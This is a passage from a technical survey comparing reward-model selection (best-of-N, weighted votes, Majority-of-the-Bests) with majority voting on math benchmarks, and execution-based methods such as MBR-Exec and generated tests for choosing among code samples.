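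The other changes to the training setup had small effects. Sampling the solutions at random instead of by score lowered the 7B model's average from 67.4% to 67.1%, and starting from a different math model lowered it to 66.9%. Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with plain right-or-wrong classification lowered the 72B model's score by 0.9 points. A similar replacement lowered Skywork-Reward's score on RewardBench by 6 points. The benchmarks differ, but the smaller drop in math fits the idea that absolute labels suit checked answers better than they suit preferences.

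The experiments don't show how much the starting model contributes. AceMath-RM starts from a policy model with extensive math training, and the chat reward models don't. Nobody in this comparison trained the same starting model once on checked answers and once on chat preferences. Liu and colleagues trained general-purpose Qwen2.5 models of various sizes on AceMath's data. On GSM8K, models of every size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters improved steadily during training, but on Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and MMLU STEM, the smallest ones barely improved. So correct labels aren't enough if the reward model lacks the knowledge to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.

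AceMath-RM 72B's accuracy kept rising as it chose from more samples. On solutions from AceMath's 7B policy model, its average accuracy over the seven datasets rose from 72.6% with 8 samples to 74.4% with 128, a modest gain of 1.8 points for 16 times as many samples. The test favours AceMath-RM, since part of its training data came from the same family of policy models.

### What a mixed pool can hide

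The AceMath table has no row for a random pick, so it doesn't show directly whether the chat reward models do better than chance, but a rough estimate is possible. The paper gives the accuracy of four of the eight models in the pool when they answer each problem once, and their average over the seven datasets is 58%. The other four are two models from an older Qwen math series and two 7-billion-parameter models, which probably don't raise that figure. The chat reward models score 61% to 63%, so they are probably a few points above chance, which is where they would score if they couldn't tell correct solutions from wrong ones at all.

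But a chooser can beat chance in this pool without checking the mathematics. The eight models differ greatly in ability, from Llama-3.1-8B, which solves 52% of the full MATH dataset, to Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which solves 86%, so a chooser can do well by recognising which model wrote each solution. Suppose a chooser ignores the calculations and always picks a solution by one of the two Qwen2.5-Math models if there is one, and otherwise picks at random. At least one such solution is present in 91% of draws, and these two models solve 84% to 86% of MATH problems, so the chooser would get roughly 82% or 83% right. That matches the majority vote on MATH500 and beats every chat reward model in the table.

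A reward model can also choose worse solutions if it gives high scores to a weak model's writing style. A helpful or harmful effect of style would be hard to see in an average over all 64 candidates. AceMath-RM has an advantage in this comparison because at least four of the models in the pool also wrote solutions for its training data.

Whether a reward model beats majority voting can depend on the pool of solutions. The math reward model Skywork-o1 beat the vote by 1.3 points in AceMath's mixed pool. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested what appears to be the same model on eight solutions per problem, all from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. It averaged 64.8% on the same seven sources of problems, against 66.2% for the vote. The two teams may have combined the step scores differently, so the pool may not be the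 only reason for the reversal.

### Process reward models against the vote

Other math reward models besides Skywork-o1 also lost to the vote in that experiment. Zhang and colleagues tested seven process reward models from other groups and two they had trained themselves on public datasets. All nine averaged between 61.6% and 64.9%, below the vote's 66.2%. On MMLU STEM they trailed the vote by 3 to 7 points. Losing to a vote over eight samples is therefore not unique to chat reward models, and such a loss alone doesn't show that a reward model has learned nothing about correctness.

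The source of the step labels made little difference to selection. Labels from continuations (the Math-Shepherd method) gave 65.9%, labels from a language model acting as judge gave 65.3%, and labels from people gave 64.9%. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, the order was the reverse. Human labels scored 56.5, the judge's labels 46.5 and continuation labels 40.1. (The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones.)

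Zhang and colleagues offer a reason for the reversal. Policy models often reach the right answer through a faulty step, especially on harder problems. A reward model that detects the fault gives the solution a low score, so best-of-N rejects a right answer that it would have kept with a reward model that missed the fault. Process reward models may therefore lose some accuracy relative to the vote because they correctly penalize faulty steps. The differences in selection accuracy are only about a point, though, so the reversal is weaker evidence than the ProcessBench scores suggest.

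The same paper introduced two process reward models that do beat the vote. For their training data, Zhang and colleagues counted a step as right if any of eight continuations from it reached the reference answer. They then discarded every solution where a language-model judge disagreed with these labels about where the error was. In a trial, this filter kept about 40% of the data. The 7B model averaged 67.6% and beat the vote on all seven datasets. The 72B model averaged 69.3%, less than half a point above the 68.9% of Qwen2.5-Math-RM, an outcome reward model of the same size trained on labels for whole solutions. The oracle reached 74.7%.

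*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* points the same way. In this paper, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a process reward model that estimates, for each step, the chance that it breaks a valid solution and the chance that it repairs a broken one. They tested it on MATH500 with six policy models and averaged best-of-N accuracy over five values of N from 8 to 128. With both step labels and answer labels the model averaged 74.4%. With answer labels alone it still averaged 74.2%, and with step labels alone 72.0%. (Their set of step labels was small, which may account for some of the difference.)

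Gan and colleagues also report the accuracy of a single sample, 64.4% on average, so readers can see when a chooser does worse than that, which the other tables would hide. A reward model they trained only on human step labels usually beat a single sample, but on solutions from a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, its picks were correct 46.0% of the time, compared with 51.6% for a single sample. It must have tended to score incorrect solutions from that model higher than correct ones.

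Another of their baselines learned partly from its own confident guesses at missing step labels. For four of the six policy models, its accuracy was within 0.2 points of a single sample's. A scorer blind to correctness would match single-sample accuracy on average, but a random pick on 500 problems would typically miss it by a point or more. More likely, many solutions tied for the top score and the software returned the first one. For another policy model, the same baseline gained 8 points over a single sample, so its scores were sometimes informative.

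### Best-of-128 against a vote of 128

Rakhsha and colleagues avoid the mixed-pool problem by testing one policy model at a time. Their policy models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-3B, and their chat reward models were ArmoRM and GRM. In an appendix, they repeated the experiments with a newer model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They generated 512 solutions for each of 500 questions per dataset, split them into four batches of 128, and gave every chooser the same batches. The table gives their results on MATH500, in percent. The last two columns show methods that combine scores with votes.

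| Policy model | Reward model | Best-of-128 | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Majority-of-the-Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ArmoRM | 51.55 | 60.65 | 62.90 | 62.90 |
| | GRM | 56.65 | 60.65 | 63.55 | 64.30 |
| | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 54.50 | 60.65 | 65.05 | 63.95 |
| Gemma-2-9B | ArmoRM | 52.20 | 52.90 | 53.85 | 56.15 |
| | GRM | 54.95 | 52.90 | 56.15 | 57.45 |
| | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 55.85 | 52.90 | 57.95 | 59.45 |
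| Qwen2.5-3B | ArmoRM | 60.60 | 66.40 | 67.10 | 68.50 |
| | GRM | 63.95 | 66.40 | 67.45 | 69.95 |
| | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 63.35 | 66.40 | 68.80 | 69.70 |

With ArmoRM and GRM, best-of-128 does worse than the plain vote in five of the six pairings, by up to 9 points, though the gap for ArmoRM with Gemma is within the margin of error. The paper gives standard errors of about 1.1 points for most of these figures, but they assume that all 2,000 runs (four batches for each of 500 questions) are independent. Batches for the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so how the methods would do on new questions is more uncertain than these standard errors imply.

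Best-of-128 beats the vote in 31 of 45 pairings across the paper's five datasets. It wins 7 of 9 pairings on GSM8K, 7 of 9 on MMLU-Pro mathematics, 6 of 9 on MMLU-Pro chemistry and all 9 on CommonsenseQA, but only 2 of 9 on MATH500. It sometimes wins by a large margin, as with ArmoRM and Gemma on MMLU-Pro mathematics, where it gets 60.5% and the vote gets 50.0%.

Whether best-of-N beats the vote depends as much on the policy model as on the dataset. Best-of-128 beats the vote in 14 of 15 pairings with Gemma, 10 of 15 with Qwen and 7 of 15 with Llama. Wrong answers are more likely to agree and outvote the correct one on multiple-choice questions, because there are few options. This can't be the whole explanation, since GSM8K isn't multiple choice. The gap between best-of-N and the vote thus partly reflects the policy model's wrong answers. A claim that chat reward models are worse than voting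 needs to name the dataset and the policy model.

The comparison is also uneven because a vote pools 128 solutions, so one unusual solution hardly affects it, while best-of-128 takes its answer from the single highest-scoring solution. Testing whether the scores contain information that the vote lacks requires combining the two.

### Adding scores to the votes

The weighted vote is the simplest way to combine votes with reward scores. On MATH500, it beats both the plain vote (by 0.7 to 5 points) and best-of-128 (by up to 11 points) in all nine pairings. If every answer to a question had the same average score, the weighted vote would converge to the plain vote. The gains over the plain vote therefore mean that correct answers tend to have higher average scores on at least some questions where the vote alone goes wrong.

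On other datasets, the accuracy of the weighted vote depends heavily on the reward model. It beats the plain vote in all 15 pairings of dataset and policy model with ArmoRM, but in only 7 with GRM, and its losses with GRM are large. On CommonsenseQA with Llama, for example, the plain vote gets 75.8% and the GRM-weighted vote 36.4%. Best-of-128 gets 78.1% with the same scores on the same samples, so the order of the scores isn't the problem. Their arbitrary zero point is the likelier cause.

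### Majority-of-the-Bests, step by step

Majority-of-the-Bests doesn't have this weakness because it uses only the order of the scores. The obvious way to make best-of-N less erratic would be to split the samples into groups, find the best solution in each, and vote over the winners. With 128 samples in groups of 11, however, that leaves only 11 winners. The method uses the bootstrap instead, a statistical technique that draws new samples from an existing sample:

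1. Generate N solutions and score each of them once.
2. Draw m of the N solutions at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that the same solution can appear twice.
3. Record the final answer of the highest-scoring solution among the m.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (10,000 is plenty) and return the answer with the most wins.

The repetitions are cheap because they need no new solutions or scores. One can even skip them, since the chance of each solution winning has an exact formula. If k is a solution's rank, with 1 for the lowest score and N for the highest, it wins when all m draws have rank k or lower and at least one of them is the solution itself. The probability of this is

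$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^m-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^m$$

and adding it up over all solutions with the same answer gives that answer's share of the wins. The eight solutions to the baker's problem give these shares:

| m | 14 (wrong, four solutions) | 13 (correct, three solutions) | 11 (wrong, top score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 51.6% | 23.4% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 52.4% | 41.4% |
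| 8 | 0.4% | 34.0% | 65.6% |

With m = 1, the method ignores the scores and takes a plain vote, which returns 14. With m = 8, it returns 11, as best-of-N does. For values of m in between, it returns the correct answer. Adding 1 to every score made the weighted vote fail, but it doesn't change the results of this method.

Setting m equal to N always gives the same answer as best-of-N, because the top-scoring solution appears in at least 63% of the draws and wins whenever it appears. A larger m also makes the winners less varied, so the bootstrap is a worse guide to how best-of-m would do on fresh samples. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the scores, the estimated shares approach the true ones as N grows, provided m also grows but m/N falls toward zero.

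They tried two rules for choosing m. The first sets m to the square root of N, or 11 for 128 samples. The second sets m by testing a series of values, each three quarters of the one before, and taking the one where the shares change least from one value to the next. The two rules gave nearly the same accuracy. The figures in the MATH500 table are for the second rule.

### What the gains say about the scores

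Majority-of-the-Bests beats best-of-128 in all nine MATH500 pairings, by 2.5 to 11 points. Over all five datasets with ArmoRM and GRM, it does better in 23 of 30 pairings, ties in two and does slightly worse in five, none of them on MATH500. (The abstract's count of 25 improvements includes the ties.)

The comparison with the plain vote is more informative about the scores. Majority-of-the-Bests beats the plain vote in all 45 pairings when the Skywork model is included, by 0.6 to nearly 15 points. With m = 11, the 25 highest-scoring solutions out of 128 hold 91% of the weight. If the scores were strictly blind, those 25 would be a random selection, and a vote dominated by them would be noisier than a vote of all 128 and usually a little worse. The 45 results aren't independent, because they reuse the same questions and solutions, but they are still hard to reconcile with strict blindness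 in these three chat reward models.

Rakhsha and colleagues didn't test whether errors in otherwise well-written solutions affect the scores. A reward model that only gave low scores to muddled or unfinished solutions would also improve a vote, since such solutions are more often wrong.

On some questions, the scores usually favor wrong solutions. In an analysis of MMLU-Pro mathematics with Gemma and ArmoRM, the researchers left out questions with a pairwise accuracy below 25%, because no method had a chance of success on them. At that accuracy, a wrong solution outscores a correct one at least three times out of four. An average over questions combines these with questions on which ArmoRM ranks solutions well.

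Best-of-128 wastes information that a vote can use, perhaps because the tail ratio settles at a moderate value, or perhaps because it rises among the very highest scores. Majority-of-the-Bests helps in the second case too, because with m = 11 the top solution has only 8% of the weight. Accuracy at a single N is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

The newer Skywork model doesn't remove the problem on MATH500. With every policy model, it gains more from a weighted vote than ArmoRM or GRM does, but weighted votes depend on both the scale and the quality of the scores. On the two measures that use only the order of the scores, it is about level with GRM, although it has 8 billion parameters and GRM has 3 billion. Best-of-128 with the Skywork model is 2 points worse than with GRM for Llama's solutions, 1 point better for Gemma's and half a point worse for Qwen's. On MMLU-Pro chemistry, it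 beats GRM by 4 to 9 points for all three policy models.

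## What happens as samples grow from one to ten thousand

Researchers have to plot accuracy against the number of samples to see whether a selection method is still improving, has leveled off or has passed its peak, because a single figure for best-of-128 doesn't show this. Several have now made such plots for up to thousands of samples.

### Ten thousand solutions per problem

Brown and colleagues picked 128 random test problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, and had two Llama-3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, write 10,000 solutions to each. They compared three ways of selecting an answer: a majority vote, best-of-N, which takes the solution that the reward model ArmoRM scores highest, and a vote weighted by ArmoRM's scores. ArmoRM was a reasonable choice because it ranked high on the reasoning part of RewardBench. For each N, they drew 100 random subsets of N solutions and averaged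 the accuracy over them.

With the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the one of the three selection methods that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%. Out of 128 problems, the number covered rose from about 106 to 126, while the number that method answered correctly rose from about 52 to 53.

All three selection methods improved at first and then leveled off. In different places, Brown and colleagues say the plateau starts at under 100, around 100, or several hundred samples. They report no decline for any method, but they don't say which gained the most, and their summary doesn't rule out a small loss of accuracy for one of the others.

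A small decline would also be hard to detect in this experiment, because one problem out of 128 is worth 0.8 points. The error bands show the spread between subsets, so they don't help at 10,000 samples, where the only subset is the whole collection. The weighted vote is hard to compare with other papers because the appendix seems to run its description together with that of best-of-N, and doesn't explain how scores were converted to weights.

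### Rare correct solutions

Problems that get their first correct solution between 100 and 10,000 samples are mostly ones that the policy model solves less than 1% of the time. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, 100 samples have about a 10% chance of including a correct solution. With 10,000 samples, a correct solution is almost certain to appear, but there will be only about 10 among roughly 9,990 wrong ones.

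A majority vote won't find rare correct solutions unless the wrong answers are extremely scattered, and best-of-N needs an exceptionally good score to find them. A tail ratio of 0.1 works well when 40% of solutions are correct, but when only one in 1,000 is, it limits best-of-N to a success rate of about 1%. Raising that rate to 50% would require a tail ratio of about 0.001. Best-of-N with ArmoRM could gain almost nothing from the extra coverage even if ArmoRM is quite good at recognizing correct solutions.

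On GSM8K, solutions with correct answers usually had sound reasoning for a chooser to recognize, though some of the extra coverage may come from lucky answers that are not worth finding. Brown and colleagues graded the reasoning in 105 solutions with correct answers, all by the smaller Llama model, and found it sound in 96. Even on problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 15 solutions, and three of the other four belonged to a problem with a wrong reference answer.

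Some correct answers on MATH may be lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, a very small language model, solved 0.27% of the problems with one sample but reached 57% coverage with 10,000, and a model that weak probably guessed many of those answers. If the Llama model's rarest successes on MATH include similar guesses, a good reward model should score them low, and the selection gap at 10,000 samples overstates how much better selection could help.

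### Plateau, decline and widening gap

A chooser has plateaued if its accuracy has stopped changing, and is in decline if its accuracy has fallen from an earlier peak. The selection gap widens whenever coverage grows faster than accuracy, which can happen while the chooser is still improving.

The gap in the MATH example grew from 42.4 points to 57.0. Coverage rose by 15.5 points and the chooser's accuracy by 0.9, so the widening came entirely from coverage. Dividing accuracy by coverage can also make the chooser appear to get worse. It was right on 49% of the covered problems at 100 samples and on 42% at 10,000, although it solved slightly more problems in total.

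A plateau in ArmoRM's average accuracy could also hide gains on some problems that cancel losses on others. To find out, researchers would need to compare the scores of correct and wrong solutions on each problem, which they can do because Brown and colleagues published their samples.

The early part of the curve is better evidence of whether ArmoRM's scores were related to correctness. Its best-of-N accuracy rose at first, so the scores were at least somewhat related to correctness.

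### Four chat reward models at 8,192 samples

Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses per problem and tested four chat reward models, ranging from 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percent, from a single sample to best-of-8,192, with Phi-3-Mini as the policy model. The MMLU column covers mathematics and chemistry questions from a broad multiple-choice test.

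| Reward model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +3.3 | −5.6 |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +15.4 | +7.6 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +41.7 | +25.4 |
| ArmoRM | +13.1 | +21.7 | +16.2 |

The paper gives margins of error of about 1 point for GSM8K, 4 for MATH and 6 for MMLU.

OASST, the smallest of the four reward models, shows the decline on GSM8K described earlier. When it picks from Phi-3-Mini's samples, it ends up worse than a single sample, so on at least some problems its highest scores must favor wrong solutions. The other three reward models chose from the same samples and stayed above a single sample, so only some chat reward models fail this way at large N.

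ArmoRM's gains show that its highest scores still carry information about correctness at 8,192 samples, but accuracy may have been higher at some smaller N. Comparing best-of-N with Huang and colleagues' more cautious method, which limits how much the top score counts, can reveal such a peak. With OASST on GSM8K, the cautious method turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain. With ArmoRM, it did 5 points better than best-of-8,192 on MATH and slightly worse on GSM8K. Both differences are within the margin of error, even with the cautious method's parameter at its best setting, so there is no clear sign that accuracy with ArmoRM had declined.

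### A math reward model that peaked at 400 samples

Training a verifier on checked answers doesn't prevent accuracy from falling as samples grow. Cobbe and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, using 6-billion-parameter models from the GPT-3 family as both verifier and policy model. Accuracy improved as the verifier ranked more solutions per problem, up to 400, and then began to fall. They suggest that a larger search eventually finds "adversarial" solutions, which the verifier rates highly even though they are wrong.

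The verifier's training data, which contained 100 solutions to each problem, may explain this. A kind of mistake that occurs in one solution out of 1,000 would appear in the training solutions for only about one problem in ten, so the verifier would have few chances to learn to reject it. But with 3,200 solutions per test problem, the mistake would appear 96% of the time.

Even with thousands of samples, the verifier's ranking was still useful. Cobbe and colleagues also took a majority vote among the solutions that the verifier ranked highest. With 100 solutions, the best number of voters was 3 to 5. With 3,200, it was about 30, which is roughly the top 1%. Solutions in that top 1% were good enough to form a better jury than the full sample, but the single highest-ranked one wasn't reliable enough to decide alone. (This doesn't prove that the first-ranked solution was worse than the thirtieth,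 because voting also averages out random errors.)

A verifier trained on checked answers may not check the reasoning either. In the same paper, a small verifier ranking a large model's solutions did much better than a large verifier ranking a small model's solutions. Cobbe and colleagues say this suggests that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse heuristics.

The peak at 400 can't be compared directly with ArmoRM's plateau at around 100, because the policy models and problems were different. AceMath-RM, a newer math reward model, was still improving at 128 samples, the largest number tested. The 2021 experiment does show that a chooser can get worse with more samples even without any training on chat preferences.

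### Search guided by a reward model

A reward model can also judge unfinished solutions, which gives its errors more opportunities to do harm. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested a method called step-level beam search:

1. The policy model writes K candidates for the first step of a solution.
2. A math reward model scores them and keeps the best b.
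3. The policy model continues each of these in K/b different ways, which brings the number of candidates back to K.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are b finished solutions.

Search was compared with b independent samples on coverage, which is whether at least one of the b solutions is correct. The results therefore don't show whether a chooser could pick out the correct one. In the main comparison K was eight times b, so search generated several times as much text as independent sampling for the same number of finished solutions, which should have given it an advantage.

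With one finished solution, search clearly beat independent sampling. On GSM8K with a process reward model, search led by more than 20 points at one solution, but it was behind at 16 and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH with a reward model trained on final answers, independent sampling overtook search at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

The deficit grew as the problems got harder. With DeepSeekMath 7B as the policy model and the answer-trained reward model, search with 32 solutions trailed by 3 points on the easiest of MATH's five levels and by 24 on the hardest. When Yu and colleagues left the hardest level out of the training data, the deficit on that level reached 33 points.

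In this comparison, search's coverage kept rising with b, but more slowly, so search lost its advantage. In a second experiment, which is closer to best-of-N, Yu and colleagues kept b at 8 and increased K, so the reward model selected the same number of candidates from a larger pool. Coverage did not improve and in some cases fell.

Failed searches were examined step by step to find the cause. A partial solution counted as valid if at least one of several continuations (4 on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures with the answer-trained reward model, the search had valid partial solutions at some step, but the reward model kept none of them.

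Wrong scores may not be the only reason. Yu and colleagues also chose the b candidates at random, with odds that depended on their scores. In the most random version, the scores should have had almost no influence, since they are estimated probabilities and differ by at most about 1. Yet this version kept at least one valid candidate more often than picking the top eight did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH, and 11.2 when the test problems came from a difficulty level missing from the training data.

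Part of that reversal could come from lost variety, so it doesn't mean that a random candidate is better than a high-scoring one. The eight highest-scoring steps may be near-copies of each other and so succeed or fail together, while eight random steps are more varied. Independent samples are also more varied than beam search's finished solutions, which often share a beginning, so best-of-N on independent samples doesn't have this problem.

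### Reasoning models and competition problems

The policy models in these experiments are old. Newer papers often use reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer, and harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

Voting can reach much higher accuracy with such models. *Best-of-∞* (2025) finds that majority-vote accuracy for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, generally rises with N. The paper estimates that accuracy on AIME 2025 would reach 90.0% with unlimited samples, which means the model's most common answer is correct on about nine problems in ten. Adding votes from Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, whose own limit is 73.0%, raises the figure to 93.3%, a gain of only one problem on this 30-problem exam. The combination presumably helps because the two models tend to make different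 mistakes.

A reward model can lose its advantage over majority voting when the policy model changes. In the AceMath comparison, the 7-billion-parameter AceMath-RM beat a vote over eight samples by 2.4 points. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) applied the same reward model to groups of eight solutions from newer Qwen3 models. It tested two sets of samples on each of four competitions, and best-of-8 scored below the vote in all eight comparisons, by 1 to 12 points. The largest gap was on HMMT 2025, where the vote got 56.4% and best-of-8 got 44.2%. AceMath-RM was trained on solutions from earlier models, which may differ considerably from those of a reasoning model. Because these tests used only N = 8, they can't show a plateau or a decline as N grows.

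Using AceMath-RM's scores as vote weights didn't solve the problem. On the weaker set of samples, the weighted vote did worse than the plain vote in all four competitions and worse than best-of-8 in three. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026), by contrast, a weighted vote was more robust than picking the top-scoring sample. It gained about 9 points on some competition sets and nothing on another. This weighted vote may have worked better than AceMath-RM's because its weights were estimated probabilities of correctness, which avoid the zero-point problem of AceMath-RM's scores.

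There is less evidence on chat reward models with recent policy models. Di and colleagues had InternLM2's reward model choose among 500 solutions by Qwen3-4B. They report that their main conclusion still held and that it helps to discard rare answers before choosing by score. This fits the idea that overrated solutions tend to have unusual answers, but this result is also for a single N.

Competition exams are also too small to show the shape of a reward model's curve in detail. If voting already solves 27 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, a perfect selection method could solve at most three more, and each problem gained or lost would move the curve by 3.3 percentage points.

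## Chat reward models against running the code

Majority voting rarely works on the text of programs, but software can run each candidate and record what it does. Several methods use this behavior to choose a program without access to the hidden tests.

### Choosing among three short programs

Take this made-up task: "Remove repeated numbers from a list, keeping the first occurrence of each in its original order. For example, [1, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2]." A policy model writes three programs:

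```python
def program_a(xs):
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in out:
            out.append(x)
    return out

def program_b(xs):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(xs))

def program_c(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))
```

Programs A and B are correct. Program C removes the repeats but also sorts the list.

The simplest method runs each program on the examples that come with the task, known as visible tests, and discards every program that fails one. All three programs turn [1, 1, 2] into [1, 2], so this filter keeps them all.

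A second method, MBR-Exec, runs every program on the same inputs and compares the outputs with each other, so it needs no expected outputs. MBR stands for minimum Bayes risk, a rule that picks the candidate most similar on average to all the others.

| Input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 3] | [3, 1] | [3, 1] | [1, 3] |
| [5, 5, 2] | [5, 2] | [5, 2] | [2, 5] |

A and B agree on both inputs, so they form a group of two, and C is alone. MBR-Exec returns a program from the largest group. It picks the program $y$ that maximises $\sum_{y'} \mathbb{1}(E(y)=E(y'))$, where $E(y)$ is the list of $y$'s outputs. This is a majority vote over lists of outputs instead of final answers, and it has the same weakness. If most of the policy model's programs had sorted the list, MBR-Exec would have returned one from C's group. The result also depends on the inputs, since all three programs give the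 same output on [1, 1, 2].

A third method has a language model write more tests, each with an input and an expected output, and returns the program that passes the most.

| Generated test | Expected output | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 2, 5] | [2, 5] | pass | pass | pass |
| [4, 1, 4] | [4, 1] | pass | pass | fail |
| [9, 3, 9] | [9, 3] | pass | pass | fail |
| [7, 6, 7] | [6, 7] (wrong) | fail | fail | pass |

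The last test contains the same mistake as program C, but A and B still win because they each pass three tests and C passes two. CodeT, an earlier method, combines generated tests with agreement between programs. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests, then multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass. The group containing A and B scores 2 × 3 = 6, and C scores 1 × 2 = 2.

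The oracle, which does run the hidden tests, accepts A or B.

### A learned score that does no better than chance

*DOCE* (Li, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared running the code with methods that only read it. Every method chose from 50 programs per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with three policy models on HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python problems, and LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of competitive-programming problems.

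| Chooser | HumanEval, CodeLlama 7B | HumanEval, CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | LiveCodeBench, CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 34.1 | 35.8 | 72.5 | 13.3 |
| CodeScore | 33.1 | 35.8 | 70.1 | 14.1 |
| Policy model's own probability | 45.1 | 54.0 | 81.4 | 16.3 |
| MBR-Exec | 52.1 | 61.3 | 86.4 | 23.7 |
| Visible tests | 70.0 | 75.4 | 88.4 | 29.6 |
| Visible tests, then MBR-Exec | 74.5 | 80.5 | 91.6 | 38.7 |
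| Oracle | 82.4 | 88.7 | 95.2 | 44.1 |

CodeScore is a neural network that predicts from a program's text whether the program will pass its tests. With CodeLlama 13B on HumanEval, its picks are right exactly as often as random ones, and in the other columns its accuracy is within 2.4 points of random. Some of the programs in these pools were not hard to tell apart. Li and colleagues sampled the CodeLlama programs for HumanEval at a temperature of 1.6, which probably produces many badly broken ones. Picking programs by the policy model's own probability, adjusted for length, raised accuracy from 35.8% to 54.0%.

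CodeScore was trained on execution results rather than chat preferences, so preference training can't explain its failure. It may be a weak model for other reasons, but the result shows that a score trained to predict correctness can still fail to pick out working programs.

Filtering programs by the visible tests closes most of the gap between a random pick and the oracle. With CodeLlama 13B on HumanEval, it closes 39.6 of the 52.9 points. Many programs can pass the visible tests, in which case the software returns the first one. Choosing among them with MBR-Exec instead adds another 5.1 points.

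Agreement between programs matters more when the final grading is stricter. Li and colleagues also graded the chosen programs on an extended set with more than 35 times as many hidden tests. The filter's accuracy fell to 63.4%, but adding MBR-Exec raised it to 76.1%, compared with 82.4% for the oracle. Comparing programs with each other helps because a program can pass a few visible tests and still fail on unusual inputs.

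These figures make MBR-Exec look better than it would in practice, because it ran the programs on inputs that a user wouldn't have, taken from the hidden tests (without their expected outputs). But about 20 of these inputs per problem were enough for it to reach its best accuracy on the extended HumanEval, and 5 were enough on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks.

As the number of programs rose from 5 to 50, MBR-Exec alone improved only moderately, while MBR-Exec combined with visible tests stayed close to the oracle. With a good selection method, more varied samples can also help. Raising the temperature for CodeLlama 13B from 0.8 to 1.6 lowered the accuracy of a random pick on HumanEval from 45.7% to 35.8%, but coverage rose from 82.8% to 88.7%, and the combined method gained 4 points.

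### Chat reward models on MBPP-Plus

DOCE didn't test chat reward models. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, did so with a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training process in which developers usually use such reward models. One part of PPE tests them on correctness, and Frick and colleagues built it as follows:

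1. They took up to 500 prompts from each of five benchmarks, including MATH and MBPP-Plus, a version of MBPP with more tests.
2. Four models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini) each wrote 32 replies per prompt.
3. Each benchmark's own checker marked every reply right or wrong. For code, this means running the tests.
4. For each model, they dropped the prompts with no correct replies or only correct ones, and most of those where under 10% or over 90% were correct. They then kept about 128 prompts per model and benchmark, for a total of 2,555.

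They measured pairwise accuracy on five pairs of replies per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect reply. They also plotted best-of-K accuracy for every K from 1 to 32, where K is the number of samples, called N in this report. Every remaining prompt has at least one correct reply, so the oracle reaches 100% at K = 32.

In the MBPP-Plus plot, many reward models peak and then decline. The table gives pairwise accuracy on MATH and MBPP-Plus, best-of-K accuracy on MBPP-Plus, and the peak and final best-of-K accuracy over all five benchmarks, averaged here over the four policy models. All figures are percentages.

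| Reward model | MATH, pairs | MBPP-Plus, pairs | MBPP-Plus, best-of-K | All five, peak | All five, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias 8B | 68 | 74 | 81.9 | 61.1 | 57.7 |
| Athene 70B | 79 | 68 | 74.8 | 67.1 | 64.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma 27B | 63 | 59 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 52.9 |
| InternLM2 20B | 70 | 58 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 59.3 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 71 | 54 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 56.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama 8B | 70 | 52 | 58.1 | 60.1 | 55.7 |
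| Nemotron-4 340B | 65 | 49 | 56.7 | 61.5 | 57.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 73 | 44 | 56.2 | 60.9 | 55.3 |
| Length baseline | 50 | 31 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 39.0 |

(Some of PPE's authors also built the Athene models.)

Most of these reward models are much worse at ranking programs than at ranking math solutions. ArmoRM, for example, falls from 71% on MATH to 54% on MBPP-Plus. The margin of error on each pairwise figure is probably between 2 and 4 points, depending on how similar the five pairs for a prompt are. Skywork-Reward-Llama at 52% and Nemotron at 49% are therefore indistinguishable from chance. InternLM2 7B is clearly below chance, so it tends to score incorrect programs higher than correct ones.

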